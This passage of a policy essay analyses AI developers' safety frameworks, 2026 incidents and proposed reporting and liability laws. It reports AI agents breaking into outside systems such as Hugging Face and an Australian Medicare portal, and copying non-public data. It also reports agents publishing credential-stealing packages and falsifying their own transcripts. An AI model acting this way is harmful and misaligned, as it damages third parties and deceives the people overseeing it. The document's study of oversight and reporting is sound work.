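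Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, replied in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that bringing about a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies. The old pledge had also always included an exception. In the first version it covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund were fairly positive about the revision, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and preferred an honest policy to one it wouldn't follow. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, criticized the loss of hard commitments more harshly but credited the company for admitting it openly.

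I think the argument about competitors is a reasonable defense of the decision. It also implies that the pledge was a poor signal, since every leading developer has competitors and could make the same argument once its promise became burdensome.

By Anthropic's own account, the earlier policy had some effect while compliance was manageable. The company says it developed better filters for blocking dangerous biological content in order to comply, and activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. That same month, it also removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the security standard it was about to meet, and called the revision minor.

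### OpenAI's clause and the other revisions

OpenAI had made its own framework conditional ten months earlier. Under the version it published in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company presented this provision as a response to changes at the frontier of AI. Withholding a dangerous capability protects people less if it is already available elsewhere.

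Stelling and colleagues found similar provisions in several frameworks. Meta's thresholds apply only if its model would "uniquely" make an attack possible, and Google DeepMind's third version lets the company justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company with fixed thresholds could lose out to less careful rivals. Critics reply that when companies measure themselves against each other, they can all lower their standards together. For example, if five developers in turn release models that each raise the existing risk by 20%, and each considers its own increase small, the risk ends up about two and a half times what it was.

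OpenAI's conditions guard against this only if the company applies them strictly, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival's system is high-risk and whether its own adjustment matters. It does at least have to announce the adjustment. Other companies weakened their frameworks with less explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind replaced the names of the councils that oversee its framework with "appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, although the Seoul text required companies to publish their reasons. Anthropic gave up the most famous promise, but it complied much better with the requirement to publish reasons.

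By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. These four companies have the highest scores in its index.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its flagship model, in late March 2025, about six weeks after the summit in France. It didn't publish a safety report for weeks, and the first version, in April, gave few details, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Google said that the March release was experimental, that it had tested the model, and that it would publish the report when the model became generally available. In August 2025 sixty British politicians accused the company in an open letter of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that the model had undergone rigorous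 safety checks.

The wording of the Seoul commitments doesn't settle the dispute. Companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be publicly transparent about how they did so, but the commitments didn't define deployment or set a deadline for a report on any particular model. Google could therefore argue that an experimental release didn't count. I think the critics have the better case on substance, since a model the public can use may do harm whatever its developer calls it. But no official body had the authority to decide the question, and Google suffered little more than some embarrassment.

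### Two readings of the record

A pessimist can argue that the commitments never bound anyone. Six companies ignored the deadline, and the leading developers either attached conditions to their promises to halt or withdrew them as their models approached the thresholds. On this reading, the companies made the same promises in 2024 because the promises required little of them then, and careful and careless companies alike moved away from them once they required more.

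There is no public evidence that a signatory released a model after concluding that its risk was intolerable, and OpenAI's framework has evidently affected what the company does. In August 2026 OpenAI paused internal work on its Astra model, which it thought might have reached the framework's critical threshold for hacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI also announced that month that it was rewriting the framework.

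On a more hopeful reading, the commitments gave outsiders a written standard. Critics could show that xAI had broken its promise about test results only because the promise was in writing, and they could compare its February and August frameworks line by line. Without the Seoul deadline, several of these companies might never have published frameworks.

But a departure is visible only if the original promise was specific. Mistral never published a framework that it could depart from, and Cohere's is so vague that critics would have trouble telling whether the company had broken it. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down partly because the earlier version of its framework had been precise, for example in defining a threshold by a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If a regulator counted broken or weakened promises, the companies that had promised the most would look the worst.

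The pessimistic reading seems right about the pledge to halt and too harsh about the rest. Because that pledge failed, a safe harbor's legal protection shouldn't depend on a promise that a developer can rewrite when keeping it becomes burdensome. The law could hold the developer to the framework that was in force when it found the hazard, and require notice before any weaker version took effect. It also shouldn't automatically require a halt when a developer reports a crossed threshold, because that would give developers the same incentive to call their results ambiguous that Anthropic had.

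If the frameworks are useful mainly as a written standard, a safe harbor could build on them, but it would also change what companies write. California and the European Union already attach legal duties to frameworks, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". If following its own framework also protected a developer from lawsuits, its lawyers would have even more reason to keep the wording vague, because vaguer frameworks are easier to follow. Cohere, which scored 8%, would qualify more easily than Anthropic. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set the frameworks' minimum content, including thresholds that outsiders can test.

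## Who disclosed AI incidents in 2026, and would a duty to report do better?

AI agents broke into outside computer systems several times in 2026 while their developers were training or testing them, and each developer had to decide whom to tell. None of these developers had a safe harbor, so their choices give some idea of how much hazard evidence developers share without one.

### The incidents

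OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it connected the attack to its own tests on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

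A month earlier, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines had entered a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and copied non-public data. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August and emailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The public learned of it from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as Smalley and Greig report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

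Anthropic said in July that its models had infiltrated three outside organizations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reports that the announcement came on 30 July and that the tests involved went back as far as April. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

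| Incident | Happened | Developer learned | Told those affected | Told authorities | Public learned | Who went public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 21 July | Soon after learning | 16 July (break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 10 September | 10 September | 23 September | Australian government |
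| Anthropic, three organizations | From April | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | July or August | Meta |
| Google | No known incident | | | | | |

With so many gaps for Anthropic and Meta, the table is better for comparing OpenAI's two incidents with each other than for comparing companies.

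Google doesn't seem to have disclosed an incident of this kind. Its agents may never have broken into anything, or it may not have looked, or it may have looked and not reported what it found. Anthropic gave Australia's parliament more information. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

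### Why the developers disclosed

OpenAI disclosed some incidents much faster than others. It took about a day to disclose its role in the Hugging Face attack and 30 days to tell Australia about the Medicare portal. Around the end of September, it told the state of New South Wales within 48 hours about another break-in. A regulator that judged care by promptness would have rated OpenAI careful in July, careless in September and careful again by October.

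Fear of exposure could explain why OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. According to a reconstruction by the software developer Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI realized it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. After that, OpenAI could hardly have kept its role secret for long.

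The Medicare case fits this explanation less well. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. So OpenAI disclosed a breach that nobody else was likely to find. It may still have worried about exposure. A week before OpenAI discovered the breach, fifteen state attorneys general had told it to preserve all its records of the Hugging Face attack, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Investigators were likely to ask for its logs, so OpenAI couldn't count on an old incident staying hidden.

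Better detection explains many of the disclosures after July. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review old training runs, which is how it found the Medicare breach. Kwon said New South Wales got a quick warning because an alarm now goes off when a model under test uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. The company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review. It had notified dozens of outside parties by 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*, and more than 100 organizations by the hearing on 6 October. That increase doesn't necessarily mean its agents' behavior got worse in those eleven days.

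The evidence that more careful developers disclose more is weak. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert flagged suspicious activity by the agents, and the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. OpenAI was therefore careless about containing its agents, but it was fairly open afterwards and published these details in its own technical report. It was less open with its outside reviewers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June.

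Legal duty seems to explain very little about who disclosed incidents. The Hugging Face attack triggered no disclosure rule in the United States, and in Australia companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, possibly because of the EU's reporting duty. But it also told the public, which that duty didn't require.

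### What disclosure cost

Within days of 21 July, AI executives were demanding more details from OpenAI, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The fifteen attorneys general sent their letter on 4 August, and Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company later that month. California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and later subpoenaed it, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had also opened an investigation.

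Most of this was probably a result of the attack itself. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, so an investigation was likely whatever OpenAI did. Coming forward may even have helped OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm, which he might not have said if the police had identified the company first. But if nobody would otherwise have traced the attack to OpenAI, these investigations happened because it came forward.

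The Federal Trade Commission's investigation shouldn't count as a drawback of disclosing the attack. Axios reports that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role, and it also covers Anthropic and other developers. OpenAI paused training and releases in response to what its agents had done, and it would presumably have needed better safeguards even if it had told nobody.

In Australia, disclosure had much worse consequences for the developer, because without OpenAI's email there might have been no scandal. The email led to a complaint from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese to OpenAI's chief executive, questioning in parliament, a government task force and a rapid review of the breaches. Albanese accepted the review's recommendations in November. One would make it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful activity by its model, according to Știrile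 ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*.

But much of the anger was about how OpenAI had disclosed the breach. It had waited a month and then written to a general address for security tips. The government called the disclosure inadequate, and Kwon said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Some of the harm to OpenAI therefore came from the delay, and a prompt report would have avoided it. It's impossible to say how much, because nobody knows how Australia would have reacted to an email in August. Another developer could conclude that it should report sooner, or that it shouldn't search its old logs.

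Customers don't seem to have punished OpenAI. The Business Times put the company's annual recurring revenue above $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. These figures are uncertain and may not be comparable, but they show no sign of customers leaving.

A narrow safe harbor, one that only barred using the company's report against it, would have done little to protect OpenAI from the investigations. The attorneys general wanted OpenAI's internal records, including notes that an agent had left for itself, and they could still have obtained and used those. A safe harbor that covered the underlying conduct would have helped OpenAI more, but it would also have protected a company that had missed several warnings.

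### What the reporting laws require

The main alternative to a safe harbor is a duty to report, which careless developers cannot opt out of. Kodama and Chen set out the Californian and European rules in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for AI companies' staff. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the bill that the Illinois legislature passed in May 2026.

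| Law | Deadline for reporting | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Already in force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and its Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Enforcement from August 2026 |

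In California a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI was spending every two days on its log review. Illinois's bill sets the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, so victims can't sue under it. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

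How a reporting law defines an incident matters more than its deadlines. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and its accompanying proposals for California that a developer can't confidently judge whether the risk has increased that much.

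Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had falsified their own transcripts, which sounds a lot like deception, but California said the attack fell below its threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), that the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. The Medicare breach injured nobody either, so it would probably have fallen outside the law even if it had happened in California. Illinois's bill has almost the same four categories, and its shorter deadline wouldn't help with incidents outside them.

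In the EU, a developer has to report a "serious incident", which the AI Act defines as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI notes that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The European Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, add serious cybersecurity breaches to this list, but neither binds a court.

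The Act also applies most clearly to models on the European market. An internal model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on 9 July, two days before the break-in, also took part. If only the internal model had been involved, the duty to report might not have applied.

In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI didn't report the incident to the AI Office, and it hasn't said whether it reported the Medicare breach there. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this. If a duty to report defines a serious incident vaguely, developers keep much of the choice they would have under a voluntary scheme, because they decide whether their own incidents are serious.

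The two regimes also require very different reports. In California, a developer has to give the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a "short and plain" description. Signatories of the EU's Code have to explain the chain of events and root cause, send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California will learn that something went wrong but may not learn enough to prevent it from happening elsewhere. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the Californian law into practice, says the state will have to make sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

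### What OpenAI asked California to change

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past an outside party's security and compromise its confidential information, and it wanted stronger security throughout development. Constantin, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), describes this as a reversal by a company that had fought the law. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* is more cautious, noting that a letter OpenAI sent the governor in August 2025 argued for harmonized rules without mentioning SB 53.

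The proposal fits the Hugging Face attack closely and would probably cover the Medicare breach. It would do much less about hazard evidence that doesn't involve an outside party's security, such as a test showing that a model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, or a model that hides its abilities from its developer. Kwon told Australia's parliament that a mandatory framework would give companies "clear expectations". The law could be a good one even if OpenAI asked for it partly out of self-interest. OpenAI had just been embarrassed by an incident of its own, and the law would apply to its competitors too. A company that has already paid for monitoring also has an obvious reason to want its rivals to pay for it.

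LawAI's amendments would go further by requiring developers to report certain events whether or not harm followed, including theft of unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. Developers would also have to report near misses they considered important to public safety. The duty would cover all of a developer's general-purpose models, because SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and outsiders can't tell whether the internal model in the Hugging Face attack exceeded that threshold. The state could demand records and testimony, and warn other developers about a shared vulnerability.

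An engineer can observe most of these events, so a developer's lawyers would have less to argue about. California's governor has already ordered officials to recommend a new definition that covers losses of control like the one at Hugging Face.

### Does a duty make screening unnecessary?

Supporters of mandatory reporting can argue that it doesn't matter who would join a safe harbor, because the government can require every developer to share hazard evidence. It doesn't have to offer careless companies anything in return, and victims keep their right to sue. A duty to report also makes honesty less of a disadvantage, because a company's rivals have to report too.

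I think this is a strong argument, and the record of 2026 mostly supports it. Disclosure was voluntary, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 30 days after discovering it. A reporting duty with New York's 72-hour deadline and a definition that covered the breach would have required OpenAI to report it by 14 August, nearly four weeks earlier.

But 84 days passed between the breach and the email, and for the first 54 of them OpenAI didn't know that anything had happened. A reporting deadline does nothing about that period. It may even make things worse if developers respond by looking less, which is why LawAI would also require them to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. OpenAI's proposal for mandatory monitoring has the same advantage. (The government was slow too. The agency's staff opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and it took nine days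 for the news to reach the prime minister's office, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.)

A duty to report also has to make silence more expensive than reporting. Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer $10 million in investigations and bad publicity, and hiding it costs the same $10 million plus a fine if someone finds out. With a 10% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $90 million for reporting to cost less on average. With California's maximum fine of $1 million, the chance of discovery would have to be above about 91%.

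These numbers leave out the added disgrace of a cover-up and the possibility that employees will report the incident themselves, which SB 53 protects some of them for doing. They also assume that the developer cares only about money. Still, a regulator that can't detect unreported incidents can't rely on a duty to report any more than on a safe harbor. It would have to work out which quiet developers are hiding something, instead of which safe harbor members are pretending.

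How easily a government can tell that a developer has failed to report a hazard depends on the kind of hazard. When an agent breaks into another organization's computers, the victim may notice, as Hugging Face did, although Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, apparently noticed nothing for almost three months. A worrying test result has no victim, and perhaps only a dozen employees know about it. The incidents of 2026 are therefore fairly good evidence for mandatory reporting of break-ins, but much weaker evidence for mandatory reporting of dangerous capabilities, where a government is more likely to need the developer's cooperation.

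A duty to report could make silence easier to interpret if it required developers to report even when they found nothing. Anthropic's statement in Australia is a rough model. If every developer had to declare each quarter which logs it had searched, what it had looked for, and what it had found, a careless developer would have to do the search or lie about it. Lying is riskier than saying nothing because a false declaration gives investigators a specific claim to disprove.

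### A duty with milder treatment for early reports

A legislature could combine a duty to report with legal protection by requiring every developer to report, treating those that report early more mildly, and penalizing those that don't report at all. In the invented example, suppose milder treatment cuts the cost of a prompt report from $10 million to $4 million. With a 10% chance of discovery, a fine above $30 million is then enough to induce reporting, down from $90 million. With a 50% chance, the developer reports even without a fine. This applies the logic of self-reporting in Kaplow and Shavell's model to a developer that is already required to report.

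The EU already has a small version of this protection, since reporting an incident under the Code of Practice isn't an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests that the AI Office could go further and treat developers that report all their incidents as acting in good faith, monitoring them rather than sanctioning them. It also mentions a more far-reaching option, a full safe harbor for developers that report, like the one in aviation. Good-faith treatment is less generous to careless developers than a full safe harbor, but the AI Office would still need some way to know that a developer had reported all its incidents.

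Protection may matter more when reporting is mandatory than when it's voluntary, because a developer that has to report can't avoid the legal risk by not taking part. Australia could soon have both a reporting duty and a criminal offense of failing to prevent harm by a model. Infobae notes that the government hasn't yet set out deadlines, penalties or what counts as a model out of control. If prosecutors can build their case on a report the company was required to file, its lawyers will want to disclose as little as possible in the first report, and they may advise against looking too hard for the next incident. Barring prosecutors from using that report against the company would reduce the problem, and they could still rely on evidence from logs, employees and victims.

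The objection is that developers shouldn't be rewarded for obeying the law. Careless developers will also have more incidents to report, so they will benefit from milder treatment more often. Both are reasons to keep the relief small. Regulators could reduce their fines for a prompt and complete report without limiting victims' claims, and could offer a smaller reduction to a developer that reports the same failure twice.

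OpenAI's three incidents show what such a rule would have to decide. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident within a day of discovering it, but after Hugging Face had gone public, so the law would have to say whether that was early enough. I would count it as early because Hugging Face didn't yet know who had attacked it, but a developer that waited until the police had its name should get no credit. OpenAI reported the Medicare breach 30 days after learning of it, too late for any of the American deadlines. The RubyGems incident would warrant a full penalty, provided the law had made clear in advance that OpenAI had to report it.

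## What have lawmakers offered developers, and what would each offer reward?

Most offers lawmakers have made to AI developers reward them for publishing a document or hiring an auditor, and hardly any reward them for reporting a hazard early. The most generous offer would have stopped victims of a mass-casualty disaster from suing for negligence, while the least generous gives developers only confidentiality. How well any of these offers would separate careful developers from careless ones depends on how easily a careless developer could meet the conditions, and on who would notice if it didn't.

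### Immunity for published documents

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. The bill covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. It defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The model had to have either helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

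A developer would not have been liable for a critical harm if it hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report summarizing its test results. In the pathogen case, the families of the dead would have lost a negligence suit even if they proved the developer was careless.

A careful developer should win most negligence suits anyway, so the immunity would have spared it little except legal fees and the risk of a wrong jury verdict.

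The exception for recklessness would also have favored developers that didn't test. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. A developer that released a model after finding it could guide a novice through growing a pathogen might well be reckless, but one that never ran the test would probably be only negligent, and the bill would have protected it.

The definition of critical harm also had an odd effect. A developer whose negligence let its model help someone poison 110 people would be immune, but it could still be sued if the model helped poison 90.

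### What SB 3444 asked for in return

A developer could have met the bill's conditions with a weak protocol. The protocol had to include a high-level summary of the developer's tests, its thresholds for critical risk, its safeguards and its security practices. But the bill didn't specify where to set the thresholds, and it required only an "illustrative summary" of what the developer "may" do if a model crossed one. The protocol also had to explain "whether and how" the developer would use outside assessors, so a developer could apparently comply by writing that it wouldn't use any. Developers could also redact trade secrets and other proprietary information from both documents.

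The bill did not require any agency to read either document. A developer also didn't need them for a new model if it could not reasonably foresee any material difference between that model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that tests less will tend to foresee fewer differences, although a court could have ruled that it should reasonably have foreseen more.

The real check would have come after a disaster, when the victims' lawyers could demand the developer's records and try to prove that it hadn't followed its own protocol. This might have been thorough, but it would have deterred few careless developers from pretending to comply. In the invented example, the careless developer has an expected liability of $20 million. Suppose the paperwork costs it $2 million, no court finds it reckless, and the lawyers have a 50% chance of proving that it ignored its protocol.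 The developer would still expect to gain $8 million from the bill (0.5 × $20 million − $2 million). Because it would lose only the immunity if caught, it would profit from pretending unless the lawyers had more than a 90% chance of success.

They would also have had to find something the developer did wrong before release, because the bill didn't require developers to follow the protocol afterwards. A developer could have described an excellent system for monitoring misuse and never turned it on.

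A developer with a similar protocol of its own could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements of the European Union's code of practice. Alternatively, it could have signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, including assessments of cyber and biological risks. That agreement had to let the government release information about its evaluations of models already on the market.

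The federal route would have been much harder to fake, since government experts would have had the model in front of them. But the bill didn't make immunity depend on what they found. A developer could have let them in, learned that its model was dangerous, and kept its protection as long as its later conduct wasn't reckless. (The wording left even that slightly unclear. A developer using either route would be "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection that contained the exception for recklessness, though a court would probably have read this as covering only the documents.)

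### Who wanted SB 3444

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The case for the bill is clearest in its provisions on other laws. A developer that complied with another state's similar framework would have complied in Illinois too, and the Act would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. A company operating in every state could have followed one set of rules and had some idea of its legal exposure. That is valuable even to a careful company, because damages from a single disaster could exceed everything it owns.

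OpenAI would also have had to do very little to qualify, because it already had a safety framework, had signed the EU's code, and had let the US government test its models. Giving a company immunity for things it already does is a subsidy, and it can't reveal anything new about the company.

Anthropic said that transparency legislation should make companies accountable and not give them a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The objection is sound for the disasters the bill covered, where careless developers would have gained the most. But "all" was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for reckless conduct and smaller disasters.

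Anthropic opposed the bill even though it could have qualified for protection as easily as OpenAI. This is weak evidence of care, because opposing a bill takes little effort and Fortune describes the disagreement as the latest round in a long feud between the two companies.

The bill never left committee. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the Senate extended the bill's committee deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May.

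### The RISE Act

In June 2025, U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which makes a narrower offer. It would protect a developer from civil suits over errors its system made while a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. If a doctor relied on an AI tool that misread a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer, unless the developer had acted recklessly or dishonestly.

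In return, the developer would have to publish a model card and a model specification, which describes how the developer wants the model to behave. It would also have to document the system's known limitations and failures, and update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. It could redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave its reasons in writing.

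The Act is the only American offer here that directly rewards developers for disclosing hazard evidence as they find it, because it requires them to publish newly discovered failures. But no official would check the documents before the protection applied, and a developer that tests little could honestly publish a short list of failures. The injuries at stake are also mostly to a single patient or client, so the Act would do almost nothing about the pathogen case, where nobody is using the model to serve a client.

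Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that a company could accept liability instead of being transparent. If it was training a model to behave in ways the public wouldn't like, it could decline the offer and keep its specification secret.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the Act is for. If the aim is to inform the public, the Act fails in the cases where the public most needs to know. Kokotajlo is right about that, and a duty to publish would fix it. If the aim is screening, some developers have to be able to decline. Those that decline can still be sued, which gives them a reason to be careful.

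Even as a screening device, the Act would probably sort developers by whether they have secrets to protect rather than by how careful they are. A careful developer might stay out to protect a valuable secret in its specification, while a careless one without such a secret would join. Many doctors and lawyers might also refuse to use a system that left them to face a lawsuit alone, so developers that sell to them might have to take back some of the liability by contract.

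### How SB 813 lost its protection

California's SB 813 began with an offer nearly as generous as the one in Illinois, but it required an outside check. The March 2025 version let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone, its certification would be a complete defense in court, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

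The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), called this near total immunity. It noted that the defense also covered companies that used a certified system. A company could notice serious problems with a certified self-driving system, put the cars on the road anyway, and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian one of them killed.

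The committee liked the idea of expert checks but suggested that certification might be enough reward by itself, because customers and government buyers would trust a certified product. The invented example supports this suggestion, since the careful developer would join even without liability relief.

The committee also worried that certified developers would have little reason to do more than the certifier's minimum. Companies using a certified system would have a reason not to look for dangers in it, because knowing about a danger could be used to show that they had caused harm intentionally. Certifiers might lower their standards to compete for customers.

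Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of lawyers who represent injured people, argued that the defense was unnecessary because courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards. Without it, the group said, a developer could still cite a certifier's good standards to show that it had been careful, and victims wouldn't lose their cases because of poor ones. A coalition of consumer and children's groups added that a developer would keep its immunity even after the attorney general began removing its certifier or the certifier began withdrawing the certificate.

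A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill, arguing that AI was changing too fast for traditional agencies to regulate and that independent experts could update their standards more easily. The bill's sponsor, the organization Fathom, had a more direct interest because it hoped to become one of the certifiers.

Technology trade groups opposed the bill even though it offered their members near immunity and didn't require anyone to apply for it. The California Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms such as "heightened care", and TechNet said industry would have too little say in the standards. Developers evidently consider more than liability when they weigh an offer, and some would turn one down because they distrust whoever would check them.

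In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but companies that only used the system would get no such protection. Claimants could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption would have protected developers very little once claimants had any real evidence, though it might have ended weak claims sooner.

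By June 2026, lawmakers had also removed the presumption. The bill focused on standards for auditors and offered developers no protection in court, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). In July, lawmakers added the clause that eventually became law, in a package of amendments responding to interested groups.

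The objections raised in 2025 explain the first cut well, and politics probably explains some of the second. In 2025 trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the bill alongside the technology industry. In July 2026 the only registered opponents were business groups, while several advocates for children, privacy and AI safety supported it. The Senate passed an earlier version 31 to 7 and the final one 37 to 0.

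The final law also dropped the "advanced" level of standards, which the June version of the bill had included for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised that level for giving developers that did more than the minimum "a credible way to show it". If auditors applied the advanced standard strictly, meeting it would have worked as a signal even without liability relief.

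### What an audit may be worth in court

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit "has been performed" to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The text doesn't require any developer to undergo an audit.

In a summary on Mondaq, a law firm calls the clause's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The benefit to developers is probably small, because a court could usually have heard about an audit anyway, as the Consumer Attorneys pointed out in 2025. The clause makes it harder for a claimant to keep the audit out of the case, but the words "not conclusive" stop the developer from arguing that the audit settles the case.

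The word "relevant" can also help the claimant. The clause covers any audit that was performed, whether or not the developer passed it. If the auditor found the developer's biology tests inadequate and the developer ignored the finding, the families in the pathogen case could use the audit as evidence against the developer.

This gives a careless developer some reason to avoid being audited. Suppose that an audit costs $1 million, that a clean one cuts a developer's expected liability by 10%, and that a bad one raises it by 20%. The careful developer in the invented example has an expected liability of $4 million and, say, a 90% chance of a clean audit. The careless one has an expected liability of $20 million and a 30% chance. Their expected gains in millions of dollars, before any benefit to their reputations, are

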